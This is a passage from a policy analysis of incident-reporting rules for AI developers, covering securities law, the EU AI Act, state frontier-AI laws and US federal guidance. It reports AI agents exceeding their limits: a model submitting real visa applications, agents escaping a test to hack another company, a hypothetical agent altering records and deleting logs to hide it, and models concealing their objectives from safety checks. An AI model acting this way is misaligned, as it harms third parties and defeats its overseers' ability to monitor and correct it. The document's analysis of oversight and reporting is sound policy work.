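These results are compatible if the effect on disclosure depends on the type of lawsuit. A fraud suit punishes a company for letting investors trade at the wrong price, and a warning limits that damage. A derivative suit challenges how directors ran the company, and the plaintiff may be able to use anything they have published. Bourveau and colleagues also measured how much companies disclosed, not how soon they disclosed bad news. An AI developer faces both pressures, because an incident report can both correct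 a misleading impression and provide evidence of carelessness.

The managers in Skinner's study also could not hide bad earnings for long. Listed companies publish results every quarter, so managers could choose only whether to disclose the news up to about three months early. A failed safety test in a developer's private logs, however, may never become public. The evidence from earnings therefore probably overstates how much lawsuits alone would speed up reports of AI incidents.

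### The four-day rule

Some securities rules require disclosure even from a company that has said nothing misleading. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. They do this on Form 8-K, which is used to announce important events between regular reports. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. If some of that information is not yet available, the company files anyway and amends the report later. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

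The reporting period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must make "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Suppose hackers break in on 1 March 2026, the company notices on 1 April, and it decides on Monday 20 April that the incident is material. Its report is due on Friday 24 April, 54 days after the break-in.

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, think the rule has worked. Strauss and colleagues report that companies now disclose cyber incidents faster and in a more comparable form, partly because of enforcement. In October 2024, for example, the SEC fined Unisys, an IT company, $4 million for describing cyberattacks to investors as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken into its systems. The rules may change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump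 Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), the White House's cyber director announced a review in March of whether federal reporting rules make sense to industry and whether they are too burdensome.

The four-day rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it fits some AI incidents badly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody had broken into Anthropic, and the cost to the company was probably trivial, so the rule would almost certainly not have required a report even if Anthropic had been a listed company. Yet the incident showed a model acting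 outside the limits its developer had set.

### AI washing

Securities law also penalises false good news. Regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first such cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so the case shows that fraud rules already cover developers that have never sold shares to the public.

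Investors bring such cases too. Strauss and colleagues count US securities class actions over misleading statements about AI: 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 their figures cover. They call this rise "near exponential". Three numbers are weak evidence for that, but the suits have clearly become more common.

Securities law penalizes false good news but does not require developers to check good news first, so a developer that publishes an untested claim and turns out to be right has broken no securities rule. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on, so "our most capable model ever" is legally safer than a specific benchmark score. A developer worried only about lawsuits could therefore make its claims vaguer, which would leave readers with less to test.

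### What changes when a developer goes public

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration statement for an initial public offering. The filing became public on 26 October. Until then, Anthropic's statements about AI risk had come mainly in blog posts, interviews and model reports. The State of AI, an industry website, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss".

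Companies face greater legal risk for what they say in a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the newly registered shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. A 1995 law protects many predictions if companies attach suitable warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. The plaintiffs are all buyers, who lose money only if the prospectus makes the company look better than it is, so section 11 favours disclosing bad news more strongly than most legal duties do.

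Anthropic's IPO filing also emphasizes risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in its risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

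The length of the warnings proves little, just as permanently low valuations prove little in accounting, but some of the warnings are specific. Nolan reports that Anthropic says its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research. Anthropic also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Investors can learn from this, as they rarely could from a product launch, that future reassuring claims may rest on weaker tests.

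Once its shares trade, Anthropic would also have to file annual and quarterly reports and follow the four-day rule. A daily share price would make investors' losses easy to calculate, and the Unisys case shows the danger of describing something that has already happened as a possibility. Earlier in October, before investors could read the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and several other unintended actions by its models. We would expect that order if the litigation argument is right, though one company's timing is weak evidence.

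### Governing AI through securities disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want to extend this system to AI as a whole. They would have the SEC:

- explain which AI incidents are material, with examples such as systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require putting things right for many customers, and loss of access to another company's essential model
- add an AI incident item to Form 8-K, modelled on the cyber rule
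- require a section in each annual report on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependence on suppliers
- keep prosecuting false claims about AI

They also want Congress to undo parts of the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for large companies to stay private. That law raised the threshold for mandatory registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000 and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Anthropic has since chosen to register without a change in the law, but other developers can still stay private.

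Their best evidence is a collection of 7,856 filings about AI on Form 8-K by 1,741 companies, from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial agreements and financial matters, such as licensing a model or buying computing power. Hardly any of them reported risks. In these filings, companies have reported good news about AI promptly and bad news hardly at all, which is the reverse of what an asymmetric timeliness rule would require. Part of the imbalance comes from the form, which has an item for important agreements but none for AI failures. Some of the companies may also have had no serious failures to report.

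Annual reports contain more information about risk, but little detail. Strauss and colleagues cite an Arize AI analysis that found 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2024 reports. They also cite academic work that found much of the text was boilerplate. SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies asking for specifics.

The proposal has practical advantages because the SEC already has the forms and enforcement powers, and there are decades of court decisions on what "material" means. Strauss and colleagues prefer this to regulating by "arbitrary technical thresholds", such as the amount of computing power used in training. But materiality measures importance to investors. Losing access to a supplier's model could be material even if nobody is hurt, and a near miss that revealed a dangerous flaw might have no effect on earnings. Reports on Form 8-K also go straight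 to the public, so attackers can read them too.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

Anthropic's IPO filing warns that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A detailed incident report carries a greater legal risk. Hoefer points out that such a report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, the facts that a plaintiff or prosecutor has to establish.

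The lawsuits against OpenAI show why lawyers worry about early internal warnings. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". None of these allegations has been proved, but when a dispute is about whether a company's promises matched what it knew, an early internal warning could be the plaintiffs' best evidence.

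Companies can avoid that risk by making fewer reassuring promises or by keeping fewer records. Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that many keep fewer records. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than sixty interviews with people who deal with data breaches, found that lawyers often told technical experts not to put recommendations in writing and limited whom they could talk to. The lawyers hoped to keep the investigations out of court, but the companies' own engineers learned less from the breaches as a result. An AI developer that did the same would have less to report, however short the legal deadline.

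A company can compare what it expects to lose by reporting an incident with what it expects to lose by hiding it. Let C be the expected loss from reporting, H the loss if the company hides the incident and outsiders find out, and r the chance that they find out. Reporting is cheaper when r × H > C, or r > C/H. The amounts below are invented.

| | Cost of reporting (C) | Cost if hidden and discovered (H) | Report if chance of discovery exceeds |
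|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $20 million | $60 million | 33% |
| Protection for those who report | $5 million | $60 million | 8% |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |
| Both | $5 million | $200 million | 2.5% |

For quarterly earnings, r is close to 100%, so hiding bad news rarely makes sense for long. For an incident inside an AI company, r could be small. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed some escapes by their AI agents only after independent researchers had found them. Protection and penalties can both lower the threshold, but even a very large penalty for hiding an incident has no effect if outsiders have no chance of discovering it. Inspections and whistleblower protection matter because they raise r.

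### Safe harbours

The weakest protection is a statement that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is the European Commission's position. This may reassure a company about the regulator's attitude, but someone could still use the facts in the report to help prove a case against it.

A safe harbour gives companies more reason to report, because it reduces the legal consequences for those that do so in good faith. Under a 2005 US law on patient safety, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialist organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records. In aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though not for accidents or crimes. The ten-day limit suits an asymmetric rule because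 a pilot who waits longer loses the protection.

In November 2026, the White House AI task force, which President Trump had set up that autumn, considered limiting liability to encourage companies to report cyber incidents. Accounts differ over who would benefit. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites an anonymous official who described a meeting on 12 November. The official said the task force wanted agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. It feared that existing enforcement standards were outdated and discouraged companies from sharing information. This would have been a sharp change, as the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences for late notification only a month earlier.

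Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, reports a narrower plan. According to The Express Tribune's copy of the story, the task force discussed protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report vulnerabilities and attacks. The same meeting separately covered national standards for incident reports by AI developers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also described the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven attacks. In its account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force urged at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" for good-faith voluntary reports. The narrower version has the better sources. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that Reuters described a discussion of options, not an adopted rule.

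A memo from President Trump followed on 7 December. It instructed agencies to spend the next year encouraging companies to share cyber threats voluntarily and proposing ways to reduce the resulting liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, so it will apply to fewer incidents wherever lawmakers make reporting compulsory.

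A bank that reports an attack on its network warns others, and often it did little to cause the attack. A developer whose model carried out the attack, however, may have caused the harm through its own carelessness. If reporting capped the developer's liability at $10 million for an accident that cost other people $100 million, the developer would have much less reason to prevent the accident. A better rule would protect the report and the speed of reporting, but let injured people sue over the harm using other evidence.

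Federal agencies can promise leniency only in their own enforcement. They cannot cancel private lawsuits or stop state attorneys general, so the memo gives OpenAI no protection from the eight states. Broader immunity would need legislation. The existing model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange certain technical information about threats. Stan writes that Congress let the act's protections lapse in January, but according to EconoTimes, a law approved on 2 September 2026 extended the act until 11 December.

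In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that shielding large technology companies from liability would make a bad security problem worse. He is objecting to a Senate telecommunications bill, which differs from a narrow safe harbour for incident reports. His objection applies most strongly to proposals that would shield companies from liability for the harm an incident causes as well as for reporting it.

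### People who own no shares

The accounting analogy fails most clearly when an incident hurts people other than investors. Suppose a model leaks the medical records of 10,000 people and each suffers $5,000 of harm, for a total of $50 million. If the developer is worth $500 billion, compensating them all in full would cost it one ten-thousandth of its value. A reasonable investor might not care about that, so securities law may not require a report. It would require one if the scandal threatened the company's sales, but that depends more on publicity and customers' reactions than on how badly the leak hurt people.

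Securities law can punish false reassurance about safety. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. A second 737 MAX then crashed, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC used the penalties to set up a fund for investors who had lost money, so the victims' families had to seek compensation elsewhere.

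The law is less settled for people harmed by AI than it was for Boeing's shareholders. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. The developer and the customer who deployed the model can each blame the other. A developer's lawyers can therefore predict the outcome of a claim by misled investors much better than that of a claim by an injured stranger, and will probably give the investors' claim more attention when they decide what to disclose.

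Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic supplement its prospectus with a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to other people. Chakravorti's register of 103 AI risks, which includes cases such as people in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, covers harms that the prospectus leaves out. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served those its conduct materially affects. A fuller statement would tell the public more, but it would not give an injured person a right to sue. A periodic document also would not bring urgent news any sooner. That would require a reporting duty triggered by harm to anyone, with its own deadline.

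## Deadlines for reporting safety incidents

The EU and three US states already require AI developers to report safety incidents by a deadline. Their laws differ more in which events count and how sure a developer must be before the deadline starts running than in how many days they allow. Those first two differences also matter more for an asymmetric timeliness rule, although summaries of the laws tend to stress the number of days.

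### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The company that supplies such a system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if the system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

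- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a supplier must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no more than 15 days after the supplier becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a supplier may meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send a complete one later. The supplier must also investigate the incident, and may not alter the system in ways that could obscure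 the cause until it has told the authorities.

This is close to what an asymmetric rule would require. Suppose a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient suffers serious harm. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says this kind of indirect link is enough to require a report under the Commission's draft guidance. The supplier would have to report while it was still unsure whether the misreading had caused the harm.

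But Article 73 lowers the standard of proof only for the cause. The harm must already have happened. If a second doctor caught the mistake in time, the supplier would have nothing to report under Article 73, even if it knew the system would make the same mistake again.

The rule has little practical effect for now, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The amendment took effect less than a week before most of those duties would have begun. The broad reading of causation is also provisional, since it comes from a draft.

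### The largest general-purpose models

The other duty, in Article 55, matters more for frontier developers. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The postponement for high-risk systems does not affect this duty.

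The Act leaves that phrase undefined. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply, fills the gap. Under its Measure 9.3, the time limit depends on what the model has done:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
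- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer need only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it.

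The Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a hacked server than for reporting a death, which makes sense if the deadlines reflect how much harm a delay could add. An intruder can move from one company's network to the next within days, whereas the harm from a fatal incident is often over by the time anyone connects the death with a model. If a model were still causing deaths, the Code's 10 days would look too long.

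The five-day category is the most useful for the incidents that AI developers had in 2026, but its legal basis is weak. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the Act's definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI still reported the breach to the AI Office.

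### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, observe that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition, which appears in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

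- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
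- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A California developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section.

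The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and losing control of a model does not qualify as one until somebody has been injured. A developer that had lost control of a model and feared it was about to disable a hospital's equipment might therefore have no duty under this section until the equipment failed and hurt a patient. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but a law about imminent danger should not depend on their choosing to do so.

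The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend it later. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, although officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES will also produce an anonymised summary each year. The public can file reports too, through the confidential portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does.

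New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but how much stricter New York's rule is depends on when the clock starts. Under the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident or learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred, according to the National Law Review. That version also covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. But Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, in which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

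Suppose a developer has good reason to suspect an incident on day 2 and becomes certain on day 30. Its report is due on day 5 under the version Hochul signed and on day 33 under the memo's wording. In California, it is due on day 45 if "discovering" an incident means becoming certain of it. The change in wording delays the report by 28 days, while the widely publicized difference between New York and California is only 12 days. The memo's wording also gives developers a reason to take longer to reach a conclusion.

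The amendments also cut New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Both laws define a large frontier developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. A developer deciding whether to hide an incident would probably worry more about customers and lawsuits than about the fine.

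### The White House demand and the federal guidance

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits. In October 2026 the White House tried to impose such a duty without a law. The day after Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications, President Trump's AI task force announced that companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relies on an Axios story of 9 October, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

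The task force's leaders soon added that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. The leaders put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), so the demand came before there was a system for meeting it. Hoefer describes the required disclosure as immediate, which would make this the shortest of these deadlines. But when nobody has defined an incident or the evidence required, a developer can decide for itself when the deadline starts.

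On 16 October, three federal agencies published more careful definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were NIST, which writes technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

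The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the limits its operator set on its task or on human oversight. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires harm to anyone. An unauthorised payment by an agent could be a control incident even if the developer reversed it within a minute, and so could contacting an outsider without permission.

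The agencies don't treat an agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker gave the instructions. Their example is a prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that the agent will read. This distinction is useful for research, because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different fix from one that breaks its limits unprompted. It is less useful for deciding whether to report an incident, since a developer may need weeks to find out which of these happened.

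Voluntary federal guidance could still gain legal force through California. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as those in SB 53. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, but it violates California law if it doesn't. Congress could also replace parts of the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would combine incident reporting and independent audits with limits on state law in three areas.

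| Regime | What triggers a report | How sure the developer must be | Deadline | Recipient and publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious harm from a high-risk system | Reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | National regulator; no automatic publication |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of the largest models | Reasonable likelihood that the model was the cause | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office; no automatic publication |
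| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | "Discovering" the incident, which the reporting section leaves undefined | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records law |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Same as California | In New York, a determination that the incident occurred, according to the governor's memo | 72 hours | State agencies |
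| White House demand | Incidents involving the developer's models, with no precise definition | No stated standard | Immediately | Federal officials |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | The developer's judgment | None that binds | Affected parties, government and the public, all voluntarily |

### One incident under every regime

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a freight company in Rotterdam finds that someone has altered 300 of its delivery records. It traces the intrusion to a frontier developer in San Francisco, which has been testing whether an unreleased agent can repair faults in a simulated shipping network. The agent may have got out of the simulation, or an outsider may have stolen an engineer's password. The agent's logs have a two-hour gap at the crucial time. Nobody is injured, and restoring the records costs €40,000. The developer's security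 team estimates a 40% chance that the agent was responsible.

On 22 March the team determines that the agent altered the records without instructions, then deleted the log entries that would have exposed the change.

Article 73 would not apply, even after December 2027, because the agent is not a high-risk system on the market. The Code of Practice is more likely to apply, assuming it covers an unreleased model and €40,000 of damage makes a breach "serious". A 40% chance is presumably a reasonable likelihood, so the report would be due within five days, by 6 March. A less cooperative developer could argue that it became aware of the model's involvement only on 22 March, which would move the deadline to 27 March. If the developer closed the case on 1 April, its final report would be due by 31 May.

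Under the state laws, the developer has nothing to report on 1 March, because nobody is hurt and it doesn't know what happened. On 22 March the deception category becomes arguable, because the agent hid its actions from its developer and the test was not designed to provoke hiding. But the developer would also have to conclude that the incident demonstrated a material increase in the risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Tampering with freight records falls well short of that, and a developer could decide in good faith to file nothing. If it decided that same day that the incident qualified, its reports would be due on 25 March in New York, on 6 April in California and within 72 hours in Illinois.

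The White House would presumably want a call on 1 March, though it has announced no penalty for not calling. Under the agencies' guidance, the developer could report a suspected control incident the same day, even though it could not yet say whether that label was correct. If an outsider had stolen the password and directed the agent, this would be a cybersecurity incident instead.

So the same facts can lead to a report on 1 March, a report in late March or early April, or no report. Only the EU's Code and the White House demand, neither of which is a statute, give the developer much reason to report while it is still unsure.

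### Requiring the answer before the report

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make reporting depend on facts that a report is supposed to help people find out. Officials want to hear about a strange event because it may reveal deception or a growing risk of catastrophe. But under the deception category, a developer must report the event only if it was deceptive and showed a growing risk. Both can be hard to establish without the investigation that a report might prompt.

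The freight example shows how much stricter such a test can be than a sensible evidence threshold. On 1 March the chance that the agent was responsible is 40%. Suppose that, if it was, there is a 50% chance that it deceived its developer, and that deception of this kind would have a 30% chance of showing materially increased catastrophic risk. The chance that the incident meets the whole definition is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, just above the 5% threshold that applies when a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. By that threshold, the developer should report, but it is still far from the determination that New York's memo describes.

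The other categories avoid this problem because a death is easy to recognise. Arnold and Llerena reply that under a law limited to deaths and enormous losses, officials would learn little they would not learn anyway. This is only partly right. Officials would know that a power cut had killed 60 people, but they might not know that a model had caused it. A report triggered by harm can still reveal the cause, but it comes too late to prevent that harm.

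The state laws set a high threshold for reporting incidents, even though an engineer could complete the required form quickly. Such a threshold would make sense if each report led to a recall. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the threshold to the burden of reporting, requiring burdensome reports only for narrow categories of events and light reports for a wider range.

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report whatever is most likely to change outsiders' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, would count even if it harmed nobody. But whether behaviour is "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected. A company used to its agents escaping from tests could honestly claim that it learned nothing from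 the latest escape. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency power to refine the list over time. This could deal with the problem if the agency, rather than the developer, decided when an event had become routine.

### Near misses and the fear of noise

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, would go further. California officials had said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Kara notes that people learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements. The brief recommends:

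- extending mandatory reporting to near misses
- covering incidents during training, testing and internal use
- requiring independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- making it easier to trace actions to the agent that took them
- specifying which data developers must keep
- trying out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- requiring developers to plan repairs, checking that they make them, and sharing the lessons across the industry

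Better tracing and record-keeping may do more for early reporting than a shorter deadline. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours doesn't help if the developer cannot tell that it has an incident to report. In the freight example, the developer lost three weeks because of a two-hour gap in its logs. If the agent had carried a reliable identifier, and the developer had stored its logs where the agent could not delete them, the developer might have settled the question in an afternoon.

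Near misses are valuable because there are many more of them than accidents, and Hoefer points out that they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly. But so many reports could overwhelm a regulator. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 2 million tasks a month and one in 20,000 produces a near miss. That company would file 100 reports a month. If an official spends two hours on each, reading them takes 200 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job, and most of the reports will probably describe minor variations on the same few problems.

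This is a good argument against sending every near miss to a regulator within 72 hours, but a weak one against collecting near misses at all. Developers could promptly report those that might soon do serious harm and send the rest in batches. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for much of this information and would let companies combine and anonymise them. In California, large frontier developers already send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and could add a count of near misses by type.

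Sorting near misses this way requires a measure of severity, and there is no agreed one yet. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set their own severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, a developer with a strict internal scale will look more dangerous than one that rates everything as minor. A regulator that punished high counts would make this worse, because the easiest way for developers to lower their counts is to stop looking for near misses.

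### A short notice, then a full report

Reporting also takes time away from incident response, because the engineers who understand what an agent did are often the ones trying to stop it. A lawyer who wants to check each sentence of a report may keep them from that work for hours. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members are large AI developers, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one activity. It argues that they serve different purposes and that a system that combines them may suit none of them.

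In the freight example, the Rotterdam company needs to know right away which accounts to lock. Other developers may need to know about the flaw in the simulation, but not whose records the agent changed. The regulator needs to know that an agent may have escaped, and later why. A single document written for all three would reach the freight company too late and reveal too much to competitors. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, so its views on how much to report deserve some suspicion, but the need for separate reports doesn't depend on its motives. California's reporting section has a gap here, since a developer must inform officials but not the company its model hacked. The federal guidance is better because it lists affected parties, government and the public separately, though all of it is voluntary.

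The usual way to keep reporting from distracting a developer during an incident is to split the report in two. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a rapid report would interfere with containing the incident, the law could require a simple notice at first and a thorough account after the developer has resolved it, or when officials ask. The notice might state what the developer saw and when, whether it is still happening, who could be affected, and how sure the developer is that a model was responsible, all of which it can report before finishing an investigation.

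Splitting the report into a short notice and a later full report also makes a low evidence threshold practical. Suppose a developer has 20 suspicions in a year, 2 of which turn out to be real incidents. A notice takes 2 hours to write and a full report takes 100. Full reports on every suspicion would take 2,000 hours, while notices for all 20 and full reports for the 2 real incidents would take 40 + 200 = 240 hours. The developer could close the other 18 cases with a line explaining what it had found. If a regulator required only full reports, keeping the work near 240 hours would mean letting developers wait until they were almost certain an incident had occurred.

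A developer that files a short notice first may never file the full report. California's form is in effect a short notice that the developer "may" amend but does not have to. It also makes a poor first notice, because the developer must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident before it has had time to find out. Replacing that line with one for the developer's degree of confidence is a small change that would make early reports much easier to write.

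A useful second report would have to answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena think a brief summary leaves open. It would cover how hard it was for the agent to escape, whether its instructions pushed it to do so, and how its safeguards differed from those on the models the public uses. It would also cover when the developer noticed the escape, how long it took to regain control, whether anything similar had happened before, and what the developer will change before restarting the test. Officials also need the power to insist on answers. The AI Office had some of that power in the Hugging Face case, where it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

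The second report also needs a deadline, and the choice of starting point matters again. The Code of Practice counts its 60 days from the resolution of the incident, and the developer largely controls when that happens. The regular updates reduce this problem, because a developer that takes six months to resolve an incident still has to report on it about every four weeks.

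## How long incidents in 2026 took to be found and reported

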